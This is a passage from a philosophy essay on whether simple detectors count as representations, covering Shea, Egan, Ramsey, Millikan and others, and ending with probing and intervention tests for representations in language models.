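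The second condition is needed because robustness doesn't distinguish success from failure. Shea imagines an earthquake in an engineer's workshop that accidentally assembles a machine that always moves to a certain point on the bench. If another jolt makes it always move to a different point, there is no reason to call this a failure rather than a success at something new. But suppose the original point has a power source, and the machine is still running only because it has recharged there several times. Then there is a reason to say that it fails when it stops elsewhere.

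This standard fits a trained network easily, since training is a form of learning from feedback. Unlike Dretske, Shea doesn't require a state to indicate anything before learning gives it a role, so it doesn't matter that a hidden unit's responses and effects develop together. Also unlike Dretske, he allows natural selection to ground explanations that appeal to content, and his account covers systems in which many internal states combine to produce one action.

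### Which correlations count

The other half of the theory concerns the relations between internal states and the world. For detectors, the relevant relation is covariation, which Shea calls correlational information. An item a in state F carries it about another item b being in state G if P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb). Shea calls the information exploitable if there are regions, such as a stretch of time or a population, throughout which

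$$P(Gb \mid Fa) > P(Gb)$$

holds for a single underlying reason. (It is also exploitable if the probability is lower throughout, again for a single reason.)

The requirement of a single reason excludes lucky generalisations. Someone who falls ill after eating meat of a peculiar green might avoid everything of that colour. The colour is a sign of harmful bacteria in meat, but suppose that in leaves it is a sign of a toxin the plant makes to deter animals. Her rule will also protect her from the leaves, but only by accident. By contrast, someone who has learned from a few young trees that the number of rings matches a tree's age in years can correctly date a tree with 42 rings, even if she has never counted so many, because the same process produced all the rings. A network's success on new photographs is like the second case if the features that distinguished dogs in the training set distinguish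 other dogs for the same reason.

Exploitable correlational information is still extremely common, so Shea adds a requirement. The information must play an unmediated role in explaining how a system performs its task functions by carrying out an algorithm, which is a sequence of operations on internal states that gets the task done. The role is mediated if the explanation works only with the help of another correlation, between the condition mentioned and some further condition. Shea calls information that meets this requirement unmediated explanatory information. If an internal state carries such information about a condition, it represents that condition.

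Shea works this through for a device that moves along a line to a power source. It has four internal components:

- r varies with the device's distance from the start of the line.
- t is a setting that varies at random until the device happens to recharge, which fixes it at a value corresponding to the location of the power source.
- δ is the difference t − r.
- a depends on δ and sets the velocity of the wheels.

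If the power source is at 10, the device starts at 4, and a is half of δ, updated every second, then initially r is 4, t is 10 and δ is 6. The device moves 3 units in the first second and reaches 7. δ is then 3, so the device moves to 8.5, then to 9.25, and so on towards 10. If it starts at 16, δ is −6 and it moves backwards. If somebody pushes it off course, r changes and the device returns. Reaching the power source is therefore a task function, because the device does it robustly and because recharging there fixed the setting and keeps the device running.

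The correlations explain how the device does this. Because r correlates with the device's position and t with the location of the power source, the difference between them correlates with the remaining distance, which is the right quantity for controlling the wheels. Shea concludes that r represents the device's position, t the location of the power source, δ the distance between them, and a the velocity to be produced. If a fault makes r read 2 units too high, the device will stop at position 8, where r is 10, and fail to recharge because r misrepresents its position.

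Each component also carries information that Shea's condition excludes. Suppose a lamp lights the bench from one end, so brightness falls steadily along the line. Then r correlates with the brightness at the device's location. But brightness explains how the device finds the power source only if we add that brightness correlates with position, so its role is mediated. The same is true of the activity of the sensors that feed r.

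Shea accepts that some indeterminacy remains. The component t could equally well represent the location of a power source or the location of something worth reaching. For such a simple device the two locations always coincide, so he thinks a theory shouldn't choose between them.

He also offers a practical test, which he regards as fallible. The best candidate for a state's content is the correlation that would most improve performance if it were stronger and most damage it if it were weaker. Suppose r matches position on 80% of runs, the device reaches the power source on exactly those runs, and brightness matches position on 90% of runs. Position is then the better candidate, because making r a perfect guide to position would raise the success rate to 100%, while making it a perfect guide to brightness would raise it only to 90%.

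The same reasoning suggests how to choose between two possible contents for the dog unit, whose activity correlates with both passages about dogs and the word "dog". If the model's predictions improved more when the unit responded more reliably to passages like "the terrier barked" than when it responded more reliably to the word, even in phrases like "hot dog", the subject of the passage would be the better candidate.

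Research on animals has a counterpart to the toy device, in which experimenters reward a monkey for choosing whichever of two collections has more objects. Activity in the monkey's parietal cortex varies with the number of objects on each side, and the monkey picks the side whose register is more active. The training makes choosing the larger collection a success, and the correlations show that the monkey succeeds by adding up the objects on each side and comparing the totals. Shea finds the same approach in a method of brain imaging. Researchers list the algorithms that could produce a person's choices, then look for brain activity that varies with the quantities each algorithm requires. They are interested in a correlation when it has a role in a procedure that would produce the behaviour.

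Rupert, commenting on the book in 2021, objects that Shea ties representation too closely to success. Cognitive scientists try to explain why people behave differently from what chance predicts, and much of that behaviour neither succeeds nor fails. For example, people who briefly see the word "stamp" without noticing it may be more likely to write "lamp" when asked for items of furniture. Psychologists will explain this result by representations, even though it's hard to say which task people have performed well or badly. Shea replies that much research probably doesn't set out to explain success and failure as such, though explaining behaviour is certainly a central concern. A defender could add that the representations involved in priming may have acquired their content from tasks such as reading. Rupert doubts that this will cover every case, because Shea's way of identifying vehicles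 requires the system to process them in the same way each time.

### Guns, bacteria and thermostats

Shea applies his conditions to Ramsey's firing pin. The gunsmith designed the gun to fire when somebody pulls the trigger, so the outcome meets the second condition for a task function, but it fails the first, which requires the gun to produce the outcome robustly. The pin responds to only one kind of input and has only one kind of effect. A causal explanation goes from the finger to the trigger, the pin, the charge and the bullet. Adding that the pin represents the pull of the trigger renames one step in this chain without explaining anything further.

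Robust outcomes are different because they depend on what Shea calls bridging. The monkey can see the objects from many angles or hear them as a series of sounds, and it can reach for the larger collection with many different movements. A description of only the stimuli and the movements would treat these as separate cases, but they have in common the number of objects and the choice of the larger collection. Shea claims that content picks out a real pattern, which a list of the local causes would miss.

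Some simple organisms fail in the same way as the gun. Certain bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field, so they swim towards water without oxygen. Philosophers have often treated this as a basic case of representation. Shea excludes it because the bacterium responds to a single cue and its behaviour, though stabilised, isn't robust. He also excludes plant roots that follow a moisture gradient in the soil.

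Some flowers open by day and close at night. If such a flower responds only to temperature, closing at night is an evolved function but not a task function. If it also responds to light, it has two ways of detecting that evening has come, and some process inside it may well represent the time of day.

For similar reasons, Shea accepts that a thermostat slightly better than the one philosophers usually discuss contains representations. It has one sensor for sunlight and another for thermal expansion, and it controls a radiator valve and an air vent. Keeping the room at a steady temperature is arguably a robust outcome, the thermostat's designer intended it, and internal states that correlate with conditions in the room help to achieve it. But Shea admits that mentioning these representations explains little or nothing that a description of the thermostat's parts would not.

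| System | Outcome designed or stabilised | Outcome robust | Content, on Shea's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing pin of a gun | Yes, by design | No | No |
| Bacterium guided by magnets | Yes, by evolution | No | No |
| Flower that responds to temperature | Yes, by evolution | No | No |
| Flower that responds to temperature and light | Yes, by evolution | Yes, slightly | Probably |
| Thermostat with two sensors | Yes, by design | Arguably | Yes, but of little use |

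Shea's theory counts many things outside psychology as representations. Hormonal signals and states of the immune system can qualify when an organism uses several routes to keep track of something that matters to it. The alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the dances of honeybees can also qualify, because the animal that produces the signal combines several cues. (Shea denies that bees use the structure of the set of dances, but a single dance can still have content through its correlation with the location of nectar.) He doesn't consider this breadth a defect. He began with psychology because scientists already use representations to explain behaviour there, but he is content to apply the same pattern of explanation to a plant if it works.

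Requiring robustness also rules out the automatic tap, which met Dretske's full condition about success and so remained a problem for Morgan. The tap has one sensor, so its state covaries with hands under the spout through only one kind of input. But if a manufacturer added a pressure pad in the basin, so that either sensor could open the valve, the state that opens the valve would covary with hands across two kinds of input and would seem to qualify as a representation. Facchin's complaint about his smoke alarm applies here. The part that opens the valve would do what it did before, and it would be strange if connecting another sensor turned it from a relay into a representation.

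Shea's best answer is that robustness comes in degrees, and so does the value of explaining something by its content. Mentioning hands adds little to an explanation of a device with two sensors, since one can simply describe both. But if a device had a thousand different inputs with nothing in common except hands, nobody could understand it without mentioning them. This answer is reasonable, but Ramsey asked for a difference in kind between representing and relaying, and on Shea's theory the systems at the border differ very little. Shea's definition still draws a line, but it matters little which side of it a simple device falls on.

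### Egan's two objections

Frances Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, accepts most of this account. She agrees that Shea has found a real cluster of properties and that it explains how organisms succeed. She first objects that the cluster doesn't settle what a state represents. In a frog's normal surroundings, the cell that sets off its tongue fires in response to flies, to small dark moving things and to nutritious flying objects. All of these correlations are objective, and the frog exploits all of them. Shea prefers the correlation with food because it explains the frog's success without an extra step. Egan argues that this reason reflects which explanations theorists find simple and transparent. If content depends on their preferences, it isn't the natural property that Shea wanted.

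In his published reply, Shea says that "unmediated" describes the causes of stabilisation, not how easy the explanation is. A frog survives because there was a fly where its tongue landed. The fly's blackness didn't keep the frog alive, although black things in a pond are usually flies. He compares this with weighing objects. Larger objects tend to be heavier, but their mass tips the scale, not their volume, regardless of which is easier to explain. He concedes that it may be unclear whether the cause is the presence of a fly or of a nutritious flying object.

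Most internal states, including most hidden units, are several steps away from any outcome that evolution or learning could reward. Shea replies with an example from vision. One set of states correlates with the colours of surfaces and another with motion at particular points, and the brain combines them into a state that correlates with the direction in which a whole object is moving. Only the object's direction explains why reaching in a certain way brought a reward. The earlier states get their content from helping to make the later one reliable. The conditions they correlate with must together make it likely that the object is moving in that direction, in a way that matches how the brain combines the states.

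This reply answers the charge that Shea's choice of content is only a matter of taste, because whether blackness or nourishment keeps frogs alive is a fact about frogs. But Egan has another example that is harder for Shea. Toads have cells that respond to moving worm-like shapes, whether or not the shape is food. The philosopher Karen Neander gives these cells the content "moving worm-like stimulus", because it describes what makes them respond and so suits an explanation of how toads recognise prey. The content "food" would better suit an explanation of why toads survive. Shea can say that a state which feeds into several later processes will often have the less specific content, as he suggests about the frog. Still, researchers who ask how a mechanism works and researchers who ask what it is good for may reasonably label the same cell differently, as Egan's view predicts.

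Egan's second objection is closer to Ramsey's. She says that even if the cluster did fix a single content, nobody would need to mention it. Shea argues that an explanation that cites only local causes would miss patterns that hold across many inputs. Egan agrees, but points out that scientists can state those patterns without the word "represents". They can say that one internal structure correlates with a state of the world across many kinds of input, and that another brings about an outcome across many kinds of movement. For Egan, the first structure is real, but calling it a representation of that state of the world is only a convenient gloss.

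Shea anticipated two forms of this objection in his book. In the first, a critic tries to explain everything by correlation, robustness and stabilisation, each taken separately. Shea answers that this would be needlessly complicated and would miss that these properties tend to occur together, so that finding some of them is evidence of the others. In the second, the critic accepts the whole cluster of properties but refuses to call it representation. Shea thinks this dispute is only about a label. Egan disagrees, because she claims that content adds nothing to the explanation the cluster provides.

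Shea later replied that robust correlations are only part of the cluster. They may explain how an organism produces an outcome reliably, but explaining why that outcome counts as a success requires the history of learning or selection. He is right about this, but Egan can add that history to her description, because it doesn't mention content either. Her description would then include everything in Shea's definition, and they would still disagree.

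Shea also needs the point that a property can explain things even if it can be defined in other terms. The temperature of a gas is, roughly, the average energy of its molecules' motion. Someone could in principle describe a kettle without using the word "temperature", but temperature would still help explain why the water boils. Similarly, if content is identical to Shea's cluster, it explains whatever the cluster explains. Egan's objection shows that the word "content" is dispensable, but so is any term that science has defined.

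Egan can still resist by denying that the cluster is what scientists mean by content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* as defending the same combination of real vehicles and pragmatic content, and as denying that any substantive representation relation holds between a mental state and the world. On her view, a researcher who calls something the dog unit has chosen a useful name for it. On Shea's view, the name is correct only if the unit's link with dogs helps explain how training made the model succeed, and the researcher could discover that the name was wrong.

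## Offline use, constancy and the difference between detecting and triggering

Shea excludes the simplest detectors by requiring robust outcomes, and other philosophers propose different conditions. Some hold that a system must be able to use a representation when the thing it stands for is absent. Others say that a representation must track a distant property while sensory stimulation changes, or that several processes must be able to use it. Each proposal is meant to explain how someone's memory of the way home differs from the metal strip in a thermostat.

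### Using a state when its target is absent

In the early 1990s, Rodney Brooks and others built simple robots that coped with their surroundings without any internal model of them. Some philosophers concluded that minds may not need representations either. In *Doing without representing?*, Clark and Toribio (1994) accepted that the robots had no representations, but pointed out that each robot faced a problem for which its surroundings supplied a usable signal. They called problems without such a signal "representation-hungry".

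A problem is representation-hungry if its target is absent and so sends no signal. In a later paper, Clark gives the example of a person on holiday in Rome who counts the windows of her apartment in New York. A problem can also be representation-hungry because the signals from its target have nothing simple in common. In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin gives the example of the pope's belongings. The pope's ring, robes and staff look quite different, and nothing in the light they reflect marks them as his.

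Clark and Toribio also discuss macaques. A monkey that grooms a high-ranking female tends to get her support in fights. Monkeys that have seen the grooming avoid fighting the groomer, even long after the grooming has stopped. By then they can't see whom the female will support, so it seems that something inside them must preserve what they saw.

Facchin stresses that Clark and Toribio posed a challenge and did not offer a proof. They allowed that someone might one day explain such behaviour without representations, and said only that nobody had done so yet. Facchin thinks the challenge rests on a false assumption, because the information that people and animals need is usually available in their surroundings. That may be true of a shopper who can read the labels on the shelves, but it is less obviously true of the macaques, unless the two allies still sit together or otherwise reveal their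 friendship.

A system uses a state offline when what the state stands for is absent from the current input. Morgan considers whether offline use separates memories and plans from simple detectors. He has already argued that detectors and maps are the same kind of thing, so the proposal is that both represent, but only states with an offline use are mental representations. This is appealing because philosophers have often used memory and imagination to argue that there are mental representations. John Locke reasoned that the things we think about aren't in our minds, so something else must be there as a sign of them.

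Requiring offline use would exclude Ramsey's toy car, whose groove he accepts as a representation of the road. Morgan says the car can't use its groove offline, because the groove works only while it is coupled to the car's motion. The car never senses the road, so it already works without that input, but it can't run through the bends without driving. If somebody held it in the air and let its wheels spin, the rudder would still follow the groove, but nothing in the car would use the result to choose a route. Morgan thinks the phrase "standing in" has hidden this difference. Clark uses it for something that a thinker can manipulate without contact with the target, and Ramsey uses it for something that guides successful action because it shares the target's structure.

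Morgan raises the offline-use proposal but rejects it. The plant *Lavatera cretica* meets the condition because its internal clock keeps turning its leaves in darkness, yet nobody credits it with memory or imagination. The condition also fails to exclude simple detectors, since cells in the early visual cortex, where the edge detectors are, seem to become active when people merely imagine a scene.

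The plant's clock and a person's memory are offline in different ways, though. In darkness, the clock keeps running without the sun to reset it. If each cycle takes 24.5 hours, the clock is an hour and a half late after three cycles, and the leaves turn late too. But the plant can't move the clock forward to find out where the sun will be at noon, whereas the person in Rome can picture the kitchen windows before the bedroom ones, or think about something else. Morgan could accept this, because he concludes that "offline" needs a stricter meaning before it can pick out anything mental.

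In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga argues that some arguments for offline use rest on a confusion. They start from the claim that a representation must be able to guide behaviour when the thing it represents is absent, but a false alarm already does this. If a cricket hears ultrasound from a loudspeaker, its bat-sensitive cells fire and it swerves away, even though no bat is there. Offline use would require more, such as cells that fired in silence while the cricket planned a route. Artiga argues that the concept of representation requires only the possibility of error. Gładziejewski's definition of map-like representations also requires a system to detect its own errors. Artiga sees no need for this, because it seems to demand representations of representations.

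He is right that these are separate requirements. If offline use were necessary, seeing the road ahead would not count as representing it unless the same visual state could also occur without the road. Offline use is still good evidence that a state is more than a relay, because a relay has nothing to pass on when its usual cause is missing.

### Tracking one property through changing stimulation

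An animal's receptors respond to what reaches its body, such as light or pressure, but the things that matter to it are often further away. Suppose a photocell faces either a white card, which reflects 80% of the light that falls on it, or a grey card, which reflects 20%. In dim light of 1,000 units, the white card sends 800 units to the cell. In bright light of 4,000 units, the grey card also sends 800. The cell responds the same way to both, so its response covaries with the light that reaches it but does not reliably indicate the card's colour.

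Human vision does better with size. If an object of height S is at a distance D, the angle θ that it fills at the eye is given by

$$S = 2D \tan(\theta/2)$$

An adult 1.8 metres tall standing 10 metres away fills the same visual angle, about 10.3°, as a child 0.9 metres tall standing 5 metres away. Yet people normally see that the adult is taller. If the adult walks from 20 metres away to 10, the angle roughly doubles, but she doesn't seem to grow. The visual system must be combining the angle with information about distance.

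This ability is called size constancy. *Reconsidering perceptual constancy* gives the traditional definition of perceptual constancies as capacities to perceive the objective properties of external objects despite variation in sensory stimulation. Tyler Burge argued in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that constancy mechanisms mark the difference between perceiving something and merely registering it. He objected that theories basing representation on biological function apply too widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* compare his objection to Ramsey's complaint about detectors.

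The tiger moth is a good test of Burge's view. When it hears the calls a bat uses to locate prey, it produces ultrasonic clicks that scramble the echoes. Sensory biologists readily say that the moth uses information about bats. The philosopher Todd Ganson writes in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* that Burge can agree, because Burge accepts that a state may have the function of registering information. He denies only that we need to call the moth's state accurate or inaccurate to explain the moth's behavior.

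Peter Schulte uses constancy to explain why the visual state of someone who sees a snake represents the snake and not the snake-shaped pattern on her retina, which is a more immediate cause. According to Justin Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* (2019), Schulte holds that a sensory state can be about a distant object only if a constancy mechanism produces it, and he adds two further conditions. The retinal pattern changes as the snake moves or the light fades, while the visual state continues to covary with the snake's presence.

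Neander deals with the same problem without a constancy requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, she holds that the visual system evolved to respond to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round. So a frog's state can be about a small, dark, moving thing even if no mechanism corrects for distance. Garson objects that a core part of Schulte's answer is only a more restrictive version of Dretske's earlier one. Schulte defends his proposal against Garson in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022).

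This dispute is about which thing a sensory state represents. Even if the photocell fails Schulte's condition, its state might still represent the light at the cell. To conclude that the state represents nothing, one needs Burge's stronger claim that registering light doesn't amount to representing it.

It is also easy to build something like constancy into a device. A second photocell can measure the light falling on the card, and a circuit can divide the first reading by the second. The result is 0.8 for the white card and 0.2 for the grey one, however bright the room is. If the device uses this result only to open a gate for white cards, Ramsey could still call it a relay, although its output now depends on a property of the card. And a remembered route has no incoming stimulation to correct for, so constancy can't be a condition on representation in general, but at most on perceiving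 things at a distance.

### Triggers and states with many uses

A state is a detector because of what it responds to and a trigger because its role is to set off one particular output, so a single state can be both. For example, when a shadow suddenly falls on certain molluscs, light-sensitive cells produce a signal that detects the shadow and triggers the shell to close quickly.

The cricket's escape from bats involves an equally clear trigger. Artiga describes how the cricket hears with 60 to 70 auditory receptors on its front legs, about a quarter of which respond best to high frequencies, including ultrasound. These pass their signals to a neuron called AN2. When AN2 fires strongly enough, the cricket steers away, and if AN2 doesn't fire, the cricket doesn't steer away. (Artiga's own definition of a detector requires both a specific stimulus and a specific effect, so what he calls a detector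 is usually also a trigger.)

He contrasts such states with the belief that it rained yesterday. Someone can acquire this belief by seeing puddles, hearing the rain or being told about it. It might lead her to take an umbrella, stay at home or conclude that the pavement is wet. What it leads to depends on what else she believes and wants, and the belief's role is not to produce any single output.

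A state has a flexible use if several processes can use it in combination with other states. Having several outputs isn't enough. A smoke sensor's signal might ring a bell, unlock the doors and telephone the fire brigade, but this is only one trigger connected to three devices. Combining with other states isn't enough either. A thermostat might turn on the furnace only when the room is cold and somebody is at home. Its temperature signal then combines with another signal, but only to turn on the furnace.

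"Trigger" describes a unit less well as the unit gains more uses and combines with others in more ways. Rupert's imagined unit for John, for example, contributed to several actions. A dog unit in a language model might make "leash" more likely in a passage about a walk and "vet" more likely in one about an illness. Anyone who called this unit a trigger would have to say which output it triggers, and the answer would change with the passage. Ramsey could still describe the unit as part of a complicated causal chain, but his comparison to a firing pin would no longer fit.

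Ruth Millikan, by contrast, thinks that the simplest representations both describe a situation and direct a response. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations. On this view, a burst of activity in AN2 means something like "there is a bat over there, so turn away". The two parts can go wrong separately. If the sound comes from a loudspeaker, the description is false even if the cricket turns as directed. If there is a bat but the cricket's muscles fail, the description is true but the cricket doesn't carry out the instruction.

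Such a state can't be classed as only a detector or only a trigger, because its role is to connect a condition with a response. So the fact that AN2 triggers only one thing is no objection to Millikan. But it doesn't follow from her view that AN2 represents anything. One could also describe a firing pin as meaning "someone has pulled the trigger, so fire", but that wouldn't convince anyone that the pin has this meaning.

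Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the two-sided view covers more representations than its supporters want. Combined with the main claims of teleosemantics, which bases content on biological function, it implies that every representation both describes and directs. On a common version of teleosemantics, this follows because one mechanism has the function of producing the representation under a certain condition, and another has the function of responding to it with a certain effect. Beliefs have causes and effects of this sort too, so they would also have both kinds of content, and two-sided content would no longer distinguish an alarm in a cricket from a belief about the weather.

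### The liberal reply

Many philosophers exclude simple detectors for roughly this reason:

1. What a representation is about must help to explain the system's behaviour.
2. If one kind of stimulus always produces one response, the causal chain explains the behaviour and leaves nothing for content to explain.
3. Simple detectors work in this way.
4. So simple detectors are not representations.

Ganson and Artiga both reject the second premise. Ganson is replying to philosophers, among whom he includes Ramsey and Shea, who require representations to be decoupled, meaning that their role doesn't depend on one specific stimulus. Decoupling is a weaker condition than offline use, because a state that many stimuli can cause is decoupled even if it occurs only when one of them is present.

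Ganson accepts that the causal chain explains why a reflex occurs, but says it doesn't explain why the reflex succeeds. Suppose a bird has evolved to avoid every yellow-and-black insect. In one wood, 90% of these insects sting. In another, harmless mimics have spread and only 30% sting. The bird's eyes and muscles work the same way in both woods, but avoiding the insects is the right decision much more often in the first. Only the information that the bird's visual state carries has changed. Ganson concludes that the state has the job of conveying this information in addition to its causal role.

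He gives a similar account of the molluscs. If they moved to waters without predators, a shadow would no longer raise the probability of an attack, and they would close their shells needlessly. Florists do something similar when they use artificial light to make plants flower out of season. The plants' light receptors still set off flowering, but they no longer coordinate it with the time of year.

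The bird shows that what a state indicates can matter to an animal even when its response is fixed. But the change of wood also changes what every later state in the causal chain indicates. The nerve signal that turns the bird away is followed by the same muscle movement in both woods, yet it indicates a stinging insect 90% of the time in one and 30% in the other. By Ganson's test, this signal would carry useful information about wasps just as the visual state does. He can reply that only the visual state evolved to convey information. However, Ramsey asked what makes conveying information the visual state's job, when all it does is pass on an effect.

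The test also doesn't work for every reflex. The pupil shrinks in bright light, and its size needs to match the brightness at the eye itself. An experimenter therefore can't keep the stimulus the same while changing what it indicates about some more important condition. Ganson still counts the receptor's signal as a representation, because this reflex has the same arrangement of sender, signal and receiver as the others. That similarity is a reason to want a uniform theory of reflexes, but it is weaker evidence of representation than the change in success.

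Artiga argues that many detectors are full representations because they meet three ordinary expectations: their content helps to explain behaviour, suggests useful research, and can be false. This goes further than the view of some philosophers, who accept detectors as representations but treat them as a limiting case, "in the way zero is a number", as Millikan puts it.

Artiga's main evidence against the second premise comes from mistakes. Male clothes moths fly into traps baited with the scent of females. No female is there, so none can be among the causes present, yet females seem to be part of the reason the moths fly towards the scent. A critic could say that the moths evolved to follow the scent because it correlated with females in the past. Artiga's reply resembles the one Shea could give Egan, that on a teleosemantic theory, having this history is just what it is for the moth's state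 to represent a female.

His best example of useful research is about ants. Fire ants carry dead nest mates away when they sense certain chemicals on the bodies. Other species recognise their dead by other chemicals, and some of them bury the bodies or put them in special chambers. Calling the internal states behind these behaviours representations of dead nest mates groups cases that differ in both stimulus and response. It also makes sense of the error ants make when they carry out a living nest mate that lacks the chemical signs of life. Still, a biologist could group the same mechanisms by their function of getting rid of corpses.

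Artiga also appeals to Ramsey's own standard. If an adding machine's symbols represent numbers because we can't otherwise understand the machine as adding, then AN2 represents bats because we can't otherwise understand how a cricket avoids them. The comparison is imperfect. A number can't act on a machine, so something has to take its place, but a bat's calls do reach the cricket. Ramsey can therefore explain the escape without saying that AN2 represents bats, since the calls cause the cricket to turn and bats make such calls.

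### How four examples compare

| | Offline use | Constancy | Flexible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No, it only controls the furnace |
| Frog's bug detector | No | For brightness but not for size | Very little, it mainly helps the frog catch prey |
| Circadian clock | Yes, it runs for days without sunlight | Partly, it keeps time on bright and dull days | Partly, it times several processes |
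| Remembered route | Yes | Doesn't apply to the memory itself | Yes, it can serve different goals |

The frog's fibre shows only partial constancy. It responds in much the same way in bright and dim light, but its response depends on the visual angle an object fills rather than the object's real size. For example, a 1-centimetre fly 20 centimetres away and a 10-centimetre leaf 2 metres away both fill about 2.9°.

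The conditions classify the examples differently, so they are better understood as identifying richer kinds of representation than as tests for the same thing. Offline use matters for memory and planning, constancy for perceiving distant things, and flexible use for states that work somewhat like beliefs. A state could lack all three and still represent something, although anyone who agrees with Ramsey will need a further reason to accept this. Flexible use is the most relevant to his challenge because it concerns what a state does for the rest of the system.

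## Tests for whether a language-model feature is a detector, a trigger or a representation

Philosophers can stipulate what the parts of a thermostat do, but researchers have to find out what the dog unit does in a language model. Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, designs experiments for this purpose. She starts from three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. When a network performs a task, a pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if:

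- the pattern carries information about the property,
- the network uses that information to perform the task, and
- the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

One of her examples concerns BERT, a 2018 language model, further trained to classify sentences as grammatical or not. Suppose it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation assumes that something in BERT represents parts of speech and that it misrepresented "waltzes" in this case.

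### How Harding tests each condition

To test for information, Harding trains a probe to predict the property from a layer's activations and checks it on new inputs. Information theory explains why success counts. If Z is the property and h the activation vector, the information that h carries about Z is the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's average prediction error L (its cross-entropy loss) can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so

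$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \geq H(Z) - L$$

For example, if half of the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, the initial uncertainty about number is 1 bit. If a probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number.

Use is harder to test, because nobody knows how the later layers read the information, if they do. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers, and prefers small, linear ones because they are more plausible in that role. The experimenter changes the activation vector so that every suitable probe for the property gives a less certain answer, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. If the output then gets worse in a way that fits the property, the network was using the information.

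The last requirement distinguishes losing information about number from other changes in the output. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it was using information about number, removing that information should move the probabilities towards 50% each. If the model instead switched to "was" 99% of the time, its output might be worse, but the change would have nothing to do with number, since "was" is also singular.

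To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter corrects the activations. In the BERT example, she would change the vector until the probes classified "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then gave a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, this would support the explanation that it had misrepresented the word.

Harding presents these as ideal experiments that real experiments can only approximate. Nobody can train a probe for every other property, and some properties are so closely correlated that changing one always changes the other. She suggests comparing each intervention with random changes of the same size. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the same three conditions for research into how networks compute their outputs.

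Harding's conditions are a much better test than recording what makes a unit fire, but they wouldn't satisfy Ramsey, because a firing pin meets all of them. The pin's position carries information about whether someone has pulled the trigger. If the pin moved at random, the gun would fire at the wrong times. If the gun fell and the pin jumped forward, holding the pin back would prevent an accidental shot. Harding can accept this, because she calls her conditions building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim that they are sufficient. A researcher who uses them as a checklist could therefore mistake a relay for a representation.

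### Yetman's case for representations in language models

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, wants a stricter standard than the one common in machine learning, where, as he notes, almost any state between input and output counts as a representation. On his account, an internal state of a system represents a feature if:

- the state carries information about the feature,
- the system can exploit that information,
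- exploiting it enables the system's robust behaviour towards the feature, and
- the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

He says these conditions are together sufficient but takes no position on whether they are necessary. Unlike Harding, he doesn't tie representation to a single task. Someone's map of Toronto should help to explain all her journeys across the city, not just one. He also leaves misrepresentation out of his conditions. He denies that accuracy alone explains success or that inaccuracy alone explains failure, because a map that gets only the highways right will serve a driver who stays on them, and a perfect map will mislead someone who holds it upside down.

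If Yetman's conditions are read literally, a gun's firing pin may also qualify as a representation. Yetman calls behaviour robust if minor changes in the surroundings don't disturb it, and a well-made gun fires in rain or heat. Shea excluded the pin by also requiring a range of different inputs, and Yetman could add that requirement.

Yetman argues mainly against the best-known alternative to representation, some critics' view that language models are huge look-up tables that retrieve patterns from their training text. A look-up table can't answer a question that isn't in it, so Yetman looks for cases in which models succeed on new material.

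In a 2022 experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty examples of colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random. The model might have memorised the pairs from the internet, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space, which gave every code a new name but kept the relations between colours the same. The model still scored 36%, which is hard to explain by memorisation.

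Yetman argues that a defender of look-up tables can't avoid representations by saying the table is approximate. He imagines a translator that has stored "kitten" with the French "chaton" and gives the same translation for "kitty" because the two words share several pairs of letters. He says this system has representations because it compares new words with stored features of old ones.

This reply shows the limits of the argument against Ramsey, who would call the stored letter pairs detectors. A system can generalise without using either a look-up table or representations. A thermostat can respond correctly to a temperature it has never been in before, because its metal strip keeps bending in the same way. The colour experiment is good evidence against memorisation, and the rotated version suggests that the model uses relations between colours, but generalisation alone doesn't rule out a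 network of relays.

Yetman agrees that behaviour alone can't establish that a system has representations. He imagines a driver who has to get to her children's school by a route she has never taken. She might use a map, or she might get there by turning right at every junction. To find out which kind of method a system uses, one has to look inside it, and Yetman defends probes and interventions as ways of doing so.

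### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

A probe can succeed because it has learned something the model hasn't. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to detect this. As the notes *Probes and Validity* explain, the experimenter gives each word a random label and trains a probe to predict the labels. Because the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Suppose one probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, while another scores 94% and 60%. The second provides much better evidence that parts of speech are easy to read from the activations.

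Even a probe that detects information actually present in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another contained readable information about linguistic properties that the task didn't require. Some of it came from the networks' initial word vectors. Similarly, a neuroscientist who can infer the time of day from a person's body temperature hasn't shown that the person uses body temperature to tell the time.

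A probe may also track a property other than the one it is named for. Yetman describes work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA, a model from Meta. The probes were about 72% to 97% accurate, but when they were tested on negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently tracked something that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

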